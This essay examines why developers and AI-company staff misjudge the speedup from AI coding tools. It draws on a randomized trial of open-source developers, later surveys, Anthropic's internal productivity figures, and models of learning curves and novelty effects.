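People can use a tool for weeks and still sincerely misjudge, by a wide margin, how much time it saves them. In the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The trial tested the tools available from February to June 2025, and developers finished most of the tasks in February and March. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure doesn't show how AI affects developers' speed today.

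The gap between felt and measured speedup matters because AI companies still rely on what their staff tell them. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### Sixteen developers and their own code

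Becker and colleagues wanted developers who already knew their code very well. They started with 51 who had filled in an interest form and ended with 16, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, these developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers earned $150 an hour in both conditions.

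Each developer listed work their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split larger jobs into pieces of about two hours where possible. After the developers had made their forecasts, the organisers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Of the 246 completed tasks, AI was allowed on 136 and forbidden on 110, an imbalance that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

On tasks where AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search and edit files and run commands. They usually used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On tasks where AI was not allowed, they could still use ordinary search engines.

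Developers finished a task by submitting their change to the project, where another contributor usually reviewed it and could ask for corrections. They logged the time they spent working before and after the review, but not the days spent waiting for it. The measured time therefore includes all the work needed to meet the project's own standard, which often covers tests, documentation and house style. Earlier experiments that found large speedups had often used small artificial exercises and stopped timing when the code passed automatic tests.

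The organisers also had people label 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, noting whether the developer was writing code, reading, prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output or doing nothing visible. After dropping faulty recordings and a few others, they analysed 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

### From logged hours to a percentage

Tasks ranged from minutes to many hours, so a plain average gives a few long tasks a great deal of weight. Becker and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms and fitted the regression

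log T = a + b·AI + d·log(forecast) + error.

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and "forecast" is the developer's earlier forecast of the time without AI. Take two tasks with the same forecast, one in each condition. The terms a and d·log(forecast) are the same for both, so their expected logarithms differ by b. Adding b to a logarithm multiplies the time itself by exp(b), so the measured speedup is

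S = exp(b) − 1.

This holds for average times as long as the error term has the same distribution in both conditions, because its effect then cancels out of the ratio.

The published result corresponds to a b of about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.079. Since exp(0.174) = 1.19, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval for b extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.019 to 0.329, which converts to an increase in task time of between 2% and 39%. A 20% saving would correspond to a b of −0.223.

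Including the forecast removes much of the noise, since big jobs take longer than small ones in either condition. It also corrects for a chance difference in task size. The tasks that allowed AI were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without it, compared with 106 for the others. Dividing one average time by the other gives a slowdown of 34%. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 reduces that to about 22%, so the difference in task size accounts for most of the gap between the raw and published figures.

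### Forecasts before and after

Before randomisation, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would give a 24% time saving. After the trial, they still put the saving at 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, with payments of up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% saving on average and the machine learning experts 38%. The most pessimistic machine learning expert predicted no change, while the economists' predictions ranged from an 80% saving to an 82% increase in time taken.

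The experts were further off than the developers, although they knew the trial's design and were not taking part. Optimism about AI coding tools was evidently widespread in early 2025, so the developers' optimism probably predated the trial.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who spends the 119 minutes and thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI, which is about 50% more than the actual 100.

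### Why the feeling survived the work

The developers seem to have known how long their tasks took. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to their own logs and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The headline figure of 19% is lower mainly because it covers more tasks, so there is little sign that developers skewed their logged hours in AI's favor. They must have misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, or misremembered by the end how long it had taken.

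The developers could not tell how long a task would have taken under the other condition, because they did each task only once, with AI or without it. Tasks also differ so much that one person can learn very little from comparing the two groups. The standard error of 0.079 comes from all 246 tasks. A single developer had about 15, and with the same noise per task the standard error is four times as large, about 0.32. Even with perfect records and the same regression, a developer with a true slowdown of 19% would typically get a 95% interval from 36% less time to about 120% more, and a personal impression could not be more precise than that.

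The developers' forecasts already favoured AI, and each developer's experience was too noisy to correct that bias. Noise alone doesn't explain the bias itself, because sixteen unbiased guesses would have scattered around the truth. The developers overestimated the time savings overall but were better at judging which tasks suited AI. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers had forecast a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

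Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. The interview evidence for this is mixed. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another had not really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference in effort or approach. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they found some benefit in it, possibly comfort. The recordings don't measure how hard a task felt, but developers also rated the effort of each task from 1 to 5. Comparing those ratings between the two conditions would test this explanation more directly than the interviews do.

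Even if developers overlooked all the time they spent waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, that would explain less than half of the gap between felt and measured speedup. Waiting might be easier to overlook than typing, and the recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and idling. But waiting for the AI took only about 4% of the time, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9%. In a task that took 119 minutes, that is roughly 5 minutes and 11 minutes. For the task to feel like 80 minutes, a 20% saving on the 100 minutes it would take without AI, the developer would have to overlook 39 minutes.

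These shares may be somewhat inaccurate. The labellers started with short recordings, and many developers did not record minor corrections after a review. The analysis also excluded tasks whose logged and recorded times differed by more than 20%, which are the tasks where developers were most likely to have misjudged the time.

The way the trial collected the final estimate could also have contributed. Each developer gave one number for the whole trial, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 half as fast, and 1 no change. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after the last task. The interview outline covered what developers had expected of AI, then what they now believed it had done. Someone who has just recalled an optimistic forecast may give an estimate close to it.

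A few striking episodes can also affect a single estimate of speedup made from memory. One developer said that a task with an unfamiliar tool would have taken three more hours without AI. Another wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away. If developers remember the first kind of episode better than the second, their overall estimates will be too high. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Quentin Anthony, one of the sixteen developers, who called language models "a big dopamine shortcut button". Anthony found it more enjoyable to keep pressing a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything than to work through the problem. The interviews show that such episodes happened, but nobody tested how much they affected the final estimates.

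Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, told Davison that the work "does not fully speak to" why the gap exists. The trial's design left every participant without a comparison. The recordings show time spent waiting and reviewing, but too little to explain much of the gap alone. The other explanations are plausible, but only interviews support them.

### Objections and checks

The slowdown surprised most people, and Becker and colleagues spent much of their paper trying to make it go away. These are some of the estimates they got by changing the data or the method:

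| Change to the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that used a different randomisation scheme | 20% |
| Keep only developers who left no assigned task unfinished by accident | 21% |
| Keep only developers who used comparable editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Use the length of recordings instead of logged time | 25% |
| Make extreme assumptions about 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed in time | 14% and 23% |

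Participants mostly followed the rules. The labellers found AI use on 3 of 54 recorded no-AI tasks, and at least one of these uses was apparently accidental. Developers used no AI on about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. The organisers had removed another developer for widespread cheating.

All these estimates come from the same developers and largely the same tasks, so they make it unlikely that an arbitrary choice in the analysis produced the slowdown, but they don't enlarge the sample. The interval of +2% to +39% only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent. That is reasonable for estimating the effect on these 16 developers, but it makes the interval too narrow for predicting the effect on 16 others, because developers probably differ in how much AI helps or hinders them. Three quarters of the estimates for individual developers showed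 a slowdown, though each was very uncertain.

The tasks were short, and one participant described them as the usual kind of work but "sampled from the small end". Becker and colleagues could not say in which direction this biased the result, because AI tends to do better on small, well-defined jobs, but so do experts working in their own code. When developers listed their tasks, they also knew they might have to do any of them without AI, so they could have left out the ones they least wanted to do by hand. Randomisation does not fix this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

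The participants' expertise probably matters more than the length of the tasks. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks the developers knew well and on those that needed no documentation. The trial is therefore consistent with AI having helped people who were starting a project from scratch or working in unfamiliar code, even in early 2025. Lack of practice with Cursor and overuse of AI prompted by the trial itself may also have contributed to the slowdown.

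Developers may also have done more work when they had AI, which would make their sense of being faster partly right. Some said in interviews that having AI had tempted them to make extra changes. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where AI was allowed, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16) and AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. If AI had let them do 50% more work in 19% more time, they would have been right to feel faster. However, developers who reported that their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown. This evidence also relies on self-reports, so it is not conclusive.

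### What technical workers said a year later

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast.

METR also asked respondents three questions about value, meaning how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership. For two of these, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver the previous month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. On the only question that covered several years, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected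 2.5 times for March 2027.

Nobody measured the respondents' work, so the survey cannot show how far off their answers were. But there are reasons to suspect that some were too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two of the three value questions should also have produced nearly the same answers but did not. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts as well, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

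METR's own staff gave lower value estimates than any other group. They know about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they might have overcorrected, or AI might help less with their work. If knowing about the trial lowered their estimates, then self-reports depend on what people have heard about self-reports, which makes it harder to compare a survey from 2026 with one from 2024.

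The trial's developers felt about 1.25 times as fast, which is close to the 1.3 times that the survey's respondents recall for March 2025. The survey asked different people about value rather than time, and many of them had work that suited AI better. Even so, their memory of early 2025 is closer to what the trial's developers felt than to what the trial measured.

### Speed and value

People can work much faster with AI without producing much more value, even if they judge their speed perfectly. AI makes some tasks quicker and easier, so people do more of them, including some they wouldn't have bothered with before. In a separate note, METR distinguishes three quantities: how much faster people do the tasks they had before AI, how much faster they do the tasks they choose now that they have AI, and how much more value they produce.

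Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer finishes 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change per day. AI then cuts the code change to one hour, and with the same split the engineer finishes 4 of each.

- The old tasks took 8 hours before AI and would take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours now. The gain is 8 ÷ 4.8, or 67%.
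- The new tasks take 8 hours now and would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours before. The gain is 24 ÷ 8, or 200%.
- If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from √3.2 ≈ 1.79 to √16 = 4. The gain is 124%.

The same engineer can therefore truthfully report a speedup of 1.67 or of 3, depending on which tasks the question covers. The gain in value is between the two. It is larger than the gain on the old tasks because the engineer can shift towards work that AI speeds up, but smaller than the gain on the new tasks because much of that work was not worth the time it took before AI. METR staff use the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. When AI makes a smaller difference, the three figures are closer together. If a code change had taken one hour before AI and took half an hour now, the gains would be 33% on the old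 tasks, 50% on the new ones and 41% in value.

When people are asked how much faster AI makes them, they probably think of what they did last week, and so of their new tasks. That would produce the survey's medians of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. But these medians do not prove that the speed answers were accurate, because people who overestimated both speed and value, and speed by more, would give the same answers.

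METR derives the ordering by assuming that people know where AI speeds them up and divide their time accordingly. The early-2025 trial is evidence against this assumption. Misjudging the speedup distorts how people spend their time as well as what they report. Someone who wrongly thinks AI is fast at a task will do too much of it, and the gain in value can then fall below even the gain on the old tasks.

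The trial measured something between the first two quantities, because developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, but after AI had become available and influenced what seemed worth doing.

### Three numbers from Anthropic

Anthropic has published three figures that seem to contradict one another. The first two appear in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. The third appears, along with a survey figure of about 4, in the April 2026 system card, or safety report, for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

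| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 4 times | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, as the median of 130 research staff estimated it in March 2026 |
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| Below 2 times | The effect on the overall pace of AI progress |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, quotes the system card's description of the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the acceleration of its internal research is in line with current trends.

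Only the first of the three is a felt speedup. The second is a count, and the third is a calculation about a whole company. Kwa shows how a large increase in code and a much smaller increase in progress can both be right. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β),

where C is code, O is all the other work and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half and only C grows, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, which is about 2.8. Kwa also tried versions in which code can replace other work more or less easily. Over a wide range of assumptions, the answer stayed within 3% of 2.8.

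Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. In the estimate that Kwa uses, the pace of research grows with researchers' effective speed to the power 0.55. Researchers who produce eight times as much code could be about 2.8 times as productive, which would make research progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8). The three figures could differ this much even if nobody had misjudged any of them.

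The first step assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic says the count almost certainly overstates the real gain. In the early-2025 trial, ten developers provided enough data to compare, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had AI. Dividing 8 by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the simple model then gives a speedup of 2.1 for the researcher. Staff may also write more code that hardly matters, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work besides code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which others at METR dispute.

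The felt figure of 4 is harder to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the system card does not specify what staff were estimating. On the strictest reading, the company would be as well off without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. Redwood Research thinks a gain of 4 in this sense is very unlikely and guesses about 1.55. A looser reading is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This measures the gain on tasks people chose with AI available, and it could be 4 even if the gain on the strict reading were far lower. *When AI builds itself* says that the question referred to projects people would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded some of the tasks they took on only because AI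 made them easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower than 4, partly because respondents may not have thought through the subtleties of the question.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a given gain in staff speed would accelerate AI progress. Redwood Research estimates that if staff worked four times as fast, research would speed up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would speed up about 1.75 times. Doubling it would require staff to work a little over five times as fast. Anthropic instead puts the gain needed for a doubling at roughly ten times what it observes, which would be around 40-fold. If progress grows as a power of researchers' speed, the exponent would have to be about 0.19 for a 40-fold gain to double progress, and a fourfold gain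 would then speed it up by only 1.3 times. Neither organization's estimate comes from an experiment, so the same survey answer can mean anything from a modest acceleration to one close to a doubling.

Misperception seems to play some part at Anthropic. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Little other evidence concerns AI researchers directly. But Anthropic mainly checked positive claims, so it was more likely to find overestimates of the model's contribution than underestimates.

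### Why there is no standard discount

By 2026, METR knew of only one study, the trial by Becker and colleagues, that had both surveyed people about AI's effect on their work and measured that effect on the same people in a field experiment. Kosch and colleagues found a partial parallel in people who solved word puzzles with a sham AI, who also still felt that it had helped them after they got no benefit from it, though the tasks were very short.

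Correcting newer self-reports by the gap found in the 2025 trial gives very different answers depending on the method. The trial's developers felt 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's self-reported speedup of 4 by that factor gives 2.7. The same error can also be measured as 39 percentage points of time saved. Working four times as fast saves 75% of the time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36%, which is a speedup of only 1.6. The trial gives no reason to prefer either calculation. Both also assume that researchers using the agents of 2026 misjudge their speed as much as 16 open-source developers did with the tools of early 2025, and nobody has tested that.

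## Unfamiliarity and the learning curve

Before the early-2025 trial, more than half of the developers had never used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them worked with during the trial. This inexperience may explain part of their slowdown. When people are still learning a tool, a trial compares their early attempts at using it with unaided work they have practised for years, so it understates the tool's lasting effect.

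### What users have to learn

People can learn to operate an AI code editor in very little time. Cursor is a modified version of Visual Studio Code, the most popular code editor, and the two look nearly identical. Becker and colleagues trained each developer during a 30-minute call that also covered the rules of the trial. A developer counted as trained once they could ask Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it.

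Using the tool productively takes judgement that nobody can pick up in one call, starting with which tasks to delegate. In *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely quotes Quentin Anthony, the participant who compared language models to a dopamine button. Anthony's job includes writing low-level code for the chips that train AI models. He found the models of early 2025 "horrible" at this but good at writing tests and explaining unfamiliar code, and he used them only where he knew they were reliable. When he tried them on a new kind of task, he set a strict time limit because he found it hard to stop when a solution seemed close.

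Users also have to specify the task, including things they know but have never written down. One developer in the trial knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model did not have this information, and he found such knowledge very hard to pass on. The organisers sometimes emailed developers tips on specifying tasks, such as pointing the agent explicitly to the relevant files.

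Users also have to judge how thoroughly to check the output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Users need to check enough to catch errors without using up the time the AI saved. The right amount depends on which mistakes a model tends to make, which users learn mostly by encountering them.

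Finally, users have to reorganise their work around the tool. Anthony thinks a 30-second wait leads people to spend half an hour on social media. He uses the wait to work on another part of the task if it needs concentration, and to answer messages if it doesn't. Gergely suspects that switching back and forth itself breaks a programmer's concentration. If so, practice may reduce the disruption without removing it.

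A developer can learn Cursor's interface in an afternoon, but these working habits may take months to change. Participants can therefore look competent on a screen recording and still have most of their learning left to do.

### The shape of the curve

Researchers usually describe learning with one of two formulas. Let T(n) be the time a task takes someone who has already done n similar tasks with the tool. The exponential form is

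T(n) = L + G × exp(−n/k),

and the power-law form is

T(n) = L + G × (n + 1)^(−c).

L is the time the user eventually reaches, and G is the extra time the first task takes because the user is new to the tool. In the exponential form, about 63% of that extra time is gone after k tasks, and about 95% after 3k tasks. In the power-law form, c sets how fast the user learns. With c = 0.5, the extra time halves whenever n + 1 quadruples, so users improve quickly at first and then slowly for a long time.

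Suppose again that a task takes ten hours without AI. With AI, it takes a practised user eight hours and a beginner twelve (L = 8, G = 4). The table shows the speedup a trial would measure if it averaged over all the tasks each person has done with AI so far, with k = 10 and c = 0.5.

| Tasks each person does with AI | S, exponential | S, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% | +20% |
| 10 | +7% | 0% |
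| 20 | −2% | −5% |
| 50 | −12% | −10% |
| 200 | −18% | −15% |
| Level eventually reached | −20% | −20% |

After ten tasks per person, a tool that will eventually save a fifth of the time looks useless or slightly harmful. A tool that always slows people down by 7% would give the same average as the exponential learner. To tell the two cases apart, organisers need to measure how results change during the trial or collect data from people who are already practised with the tool.

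In these formulas, a steep learning curve means fast improvement, although people often use "steep" to mean hard to learn. The difference matters for METR's trial because a lack of improvement over a few weeks is evidence against fast learning but would be expected if learning is slow.

### What METR's data show about practice

Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning in three ways, first by comparing developers with different past experience. Of the developers, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Those who had used Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Experience with chatbots or with GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, also made no visible difference.

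The slowdown stayed about the same when each developer's earliest AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, were excluded. This check is weaker than it sounds because the 16 developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed, an average of 8.5 each, so excluding the first eight leaves only the later tasks of the developers who completed the most.

Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues could have become faster with practice without the trial detecting it. If they had cut their times by 20% between the earlier and later halves of the AI-allowed tasks, a comparison of the halves, with 68 tasks in each, would have found no statistically significant difference more than 40% of the time. This is a rough calculation using the noise per task implied by the trial's standard error.

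The third check grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, counting self-reported hours from before the trial and time since spent on AI-allowed tasks. There was no clear trend over the first 50 hours. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer was faster with AI.

Commentators gave a lot of attention to this developer, whom Gergely identifies as Anthony. But early commentators read the first version of the paper, which lacked a correction that Becker and colleagues later added in a footnote. A second developer had misreported their experience, and told the researchers that the correct figure was more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. AI slowed this developer down. Including both developers changes the estimate for people with more than 50 hours of Cursor use from a speedup of roughly 25% to roughly zero.

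Secondary accounts also give different figures. Gergely puts Anthony's gain at 38%, and reverses another number by writing that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor. The gap between 38% and 25% may partly reflect different units, since someone who works 1.38 times as fast takes about 28% less time. Either way, the evidence for a benefit after 50 hours comes from one developer, and another with more than 100 hours was slower.

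### Willison's interpretation and Rush's reply

Soon after the trial came out, and before the correction, Simon Willison, a software engineer who writes about AI tools, argued that it mainly showed a learning curve. He thought people need much more practice than they expect before AI makes them significantly faster, and that developers who have to fit it into their existing way of working slow down while they learn. He pointed out that 56% of the participants were new to Cursor and that a participant with the most experience of it had one of the biggest gains.

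Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, replied that inexperience does not explain why this trial came out differently, because some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools. This is a good argument against inexperience as the whole explanation, but a weaker one against a combination of inexperience and difficult work. A beginner's vague request may be good enough for the small exercises that earlier studies often used, but in a large project it leaves out much more of the information the AI needs.

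Rush also said that over 90% of the participants had reasonable experience of prompting language models. Before the result was known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience worried only about prompting, and the general view was that Visual Studio Code users could pick up Cursor very easily. The expert forecasters knew how experienced the participants were and still predicted large speedups. So hardly anyone expected a long learning curve, but this is poor evidence that there was none, because the same people were wrong about the result.

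Rush also accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, and said the trial did not really address this. He noted that very experienced AI users may have become worse at programming without AI, which would increase the measured speedup even if they were no better with it. He guessed that several factors contributed to the slowdown. Willison agreed that settling on one factor was a shallow way to read the study, but said the one that stood out most to him was how well the developers knew their own code.

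The trial's data are evidence against a large improvement in the first few dozen hours. They do not rule out a moderate one, and they provide almost no evidence about what happens after hundreds of hours. Even with long use, people may learn little about when to avoid AI if, like these developers, they do not notice that it is slowing them down.

### Evidence by length of use

Ten of the 16 developers in METR's first trial also took part in its second, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that these ten took 18% less time with AI in the second trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), whereas all 16 had taken 19% more time with AI in the first. The difference may partly reflect learning, but the tools had also improved, and many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten who returned may also differ from the six who did not.

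Comparing the returning developers with the new recruits in the second trial removes the effect of newer tools, because both groups worked during the same period. The 47 recruits took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more). The gap between the two groups is about one standard error on a logarithmic scale, so it could easily be due to chance. The recruits were not necessarily beginners with AI, and they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR considers all these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly avoided working without AI, and thinks the true speedups were probably larger.

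The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) has much more data on length of use. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from February 2026 and compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. Conversations by the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points among users doing the same narrowly defined kind of task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use.

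Longer-standing users were also more likely to refine their work with Claude over several steps and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. This is evidence against Anthropic's earlier suggestion that experienced users would automate more. It is consistent with people learning how to divide work between themselves and the AI, but it could equally reflect the sort of person who signed up early.

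These figures are at best indirect evidence about productivity. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and a successful conversation may not save time. Time since sign-up is also a crude measure of practice, because it does not distinguish a daily user from someone who returns once a month. The largest problem is that Anthropic could not observe people who had signed up and then left.

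Successful users are more likely to stay, and this alone can produce an apparent learning effect. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, and nobody ever improves. The average for new users is 60%. If 40% of the less successful users and 80% of the more successful ones are still there after six months, and all of them have equally many conversations, the average among those who remain is

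(0.4 × 50% + 0.8 × 70%) ÷ (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 63%.

This 3-point gain involves no learning and is about the size of the difference Anthropic found within tasks. Controlling for task and country does not remove it, because the two kinds of user can do the same tasks in the same country. Gergely's newsletter found signs of this kind of departure among about 200 software engineers. Those who had used AI tools for less than six months were more negative about them, and non-users very commonly said they had tried AI, found it disappointing and stopped.

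To distinguish the effects of learning from those of dropout, researchers have to follow the same people over time and keep measuring those who lose interest. *Evolving with AI* (2026) at least tracks developers' activity over time, using logs from their code editors. The number of characters typed rose by an average of 587 a month among AI users and 75 a month among non-users. But the developers chose whether to use AI, and typed characters are an odd measure of its benefit, since someone who delegates well may type less.

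*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and matched the responses of 94 of them across the two rounds. In both rounds, participants said the assistants helped most with repetitive tasks and early-stage work such as quick prototypes. In the second round, one participant still described alternating between productivity boosts and time wasted fixing generated code. These answers describe perceived speedup, so they cannot show whether practice made anyone faster.

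Pooled results from many studies have not shown gains rising over time. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) added programming studies from 2022 to 2025 one by one in order of publication, and the average gain settled at about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.331). The paper suggests that better models and users' AI literacy may not be the main drivers of the gains. However, the running average responds slowly to change because it always includes the old studies. If the first three quarters of the evidence had an average effect of 0.30 and the last quarter 0.42, the pooled figure would rise only to 0.33. The year of publication is also a poor measure of users' experience, because a study published in 2025 can still recruit beginners and give them an hour with the tool.

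### How surgical trials handle learning

Surgical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A surgeon trying a new keyhole operation may have done the open version hundreds of times, so an early trial can compare a beginner's keyhole surgery with an expert's open surgery. One remedy is to model how surgeons improve with practice. Ramsay and colleagues reviewed statistical methods for this around 2001 and described a learning curve by its starting level, its rate of improvement and the level at which it flattens out. Cook, Ramsay and Fayers (2004) applied such methods to surgical trials. A hierarchical model suits this purpose because it gives each surgeon a separate curve but assumes that the curves are similar, so data from all the surgeons help to estimate each one.

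An AI trial could do the same by letting the effect of AI in Becker and colleagues' regression depend on practice:

log T = a + [m + g × exp(−n/k)] × AI + d × log(forecast) + error.

Here n is the number of tasks the developer has already done with AI, g is the initial penalty for inexperience, and m is the effect that remains after practice. The estimate for practised users would then be exp(m) − 1. In the earlier example, m would be log(0.8), or about −0.22, and g would be log(1.2 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.41. This approach works only if some participants get close to the flat part of the curve. If nobody does, m is an extrapolation, and the exponential and power-law forms can fit the same early data while predicting different final levels.

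Surgeons often begin with easier cases and accept harder ones as their skill grows, which can hide their improvement. AI users may likewise give the tool harder work as they gain confidence. Random assignment does not prevent this, because a developer can still hand over a larger and riskier part of each task.

The other remedy is to recruit people who have already learned. In 2005, Devereaux and colleagues argued for expertise-based trials, which randomly assign each patient to a surgeon who performs only the operation he or she is expert in. The equivalent for AI would randomly assign each task either to a developer practised with AI or to one practised at working without it, so neither would have to work in an unfamiliar way.

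This design compares people as well as tools. If better programmers took up AI earlier, their talent would make AI look more effective than it is, and randomising the tasks would not correct this. Organisers can reduce the problem by matching developers on past performance, but both kinds of developer would also need to know the same code well, and few projects have enough of each.

### When a new model arrives

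AI models change much faster than surgical techniques, which usually stay the same long enough for surgeons to master them. Each new model can make part of what users have learned outdated. Anthropic's February 2026 sample, for example, came three months after Claude Opus 4.5 was released and coincided with the release of Opus 4.6.

Learning to describe a task clearly will probably help a developer with any model, but knowledge of which tasks to delegate goes out of date sooner because it depends on what a particular model gets wrong. Anthony's rule against using AI for low-level chip code made sense in early 2025, but someone who kept to such a rule after models had improved would use AI too little. Moving from an editor that suggests changes to agents that work alone requires a larger adjustment. In METR's second trial, some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running,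 and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

The exponential curve shows how releases can keep users from ever reaching its flat part. Suppose each release adds D hours to the time a task takes, because users have to relearn some things, and releases are R tasks apart. Users remove a fraction of about 1/k of their remaining extra time with each task. In the long run, what they learn between releases must equal what each release adds, so

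average extra time ≈ D × k ÷ R.

With D = 1 hour, k = 10 tasks and R = 20 tasks, even experienced users lose about half an hour per task. They take 8.5 hours instead of 8, so the measured time saving is 15% instead of 20%. If releases come twice as often, the saving is 10%. If habits take four times as long to change (k = 40) and releases are still 20 tasks apart, the extra time averages two hours per task and cancels the whole saving.

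This calculation leaves out improvements in the models. A better model also lowers L, so users can be faster on the day of a release than they were the day before, even though they have more left to learn. A trial that starts just after a release would still understate how much the new model helps users once they know it.

Applying this to AI researchers means extrapolating from software developers, but researchers at AI companies may have to relearn more often because they can use models before the public does. Anthropic's staff overestimated some of Mythos Preview's research contributions in their first weeks with it, which suggests that even people who build these models need time to learn what a new one can do. If the next model arrives before they have finished learning, they may never reach the productivity they would have with a fully mastered tool, so a forecast of next year's research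 should use their average productivity between releases.

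## Enthusiasm that fades after adoption

People sometimes work differently with a tool just because it is new. In their first week with a coding agent, they may use it for everything, stay up late to see what it can do and forgive it when it fails. The novelty effect is the part of this change that disappears as they get used to the tool. If a trial's organisers stop measuring after a week, they will count all of the novelty effect as the tool's effect.

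Novelty effects are easy to confuse with expectancy effects, but expectancy effects come from beliefs, which can last after a tool stops being new. A developer who has used the same assistant for two years may still be convinced that it saves time, and work accordingly. Another developer may expect nothing from a new tool but enjoy trying it. The fake-AI experiments cannot separate the two effects, because all the participants were encountering the supposed AI for the first time.

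The Hawthorne effect is a response to being studied. Becker and colleagues recorded developers' screens whether or not a task allowed AI, so any extra care from being watched should have affected both conditions about equally. Novelty affects only the tasks where AI is allowed, so its effect remains in the comparison between the two conditions.

### How novelty changes the work

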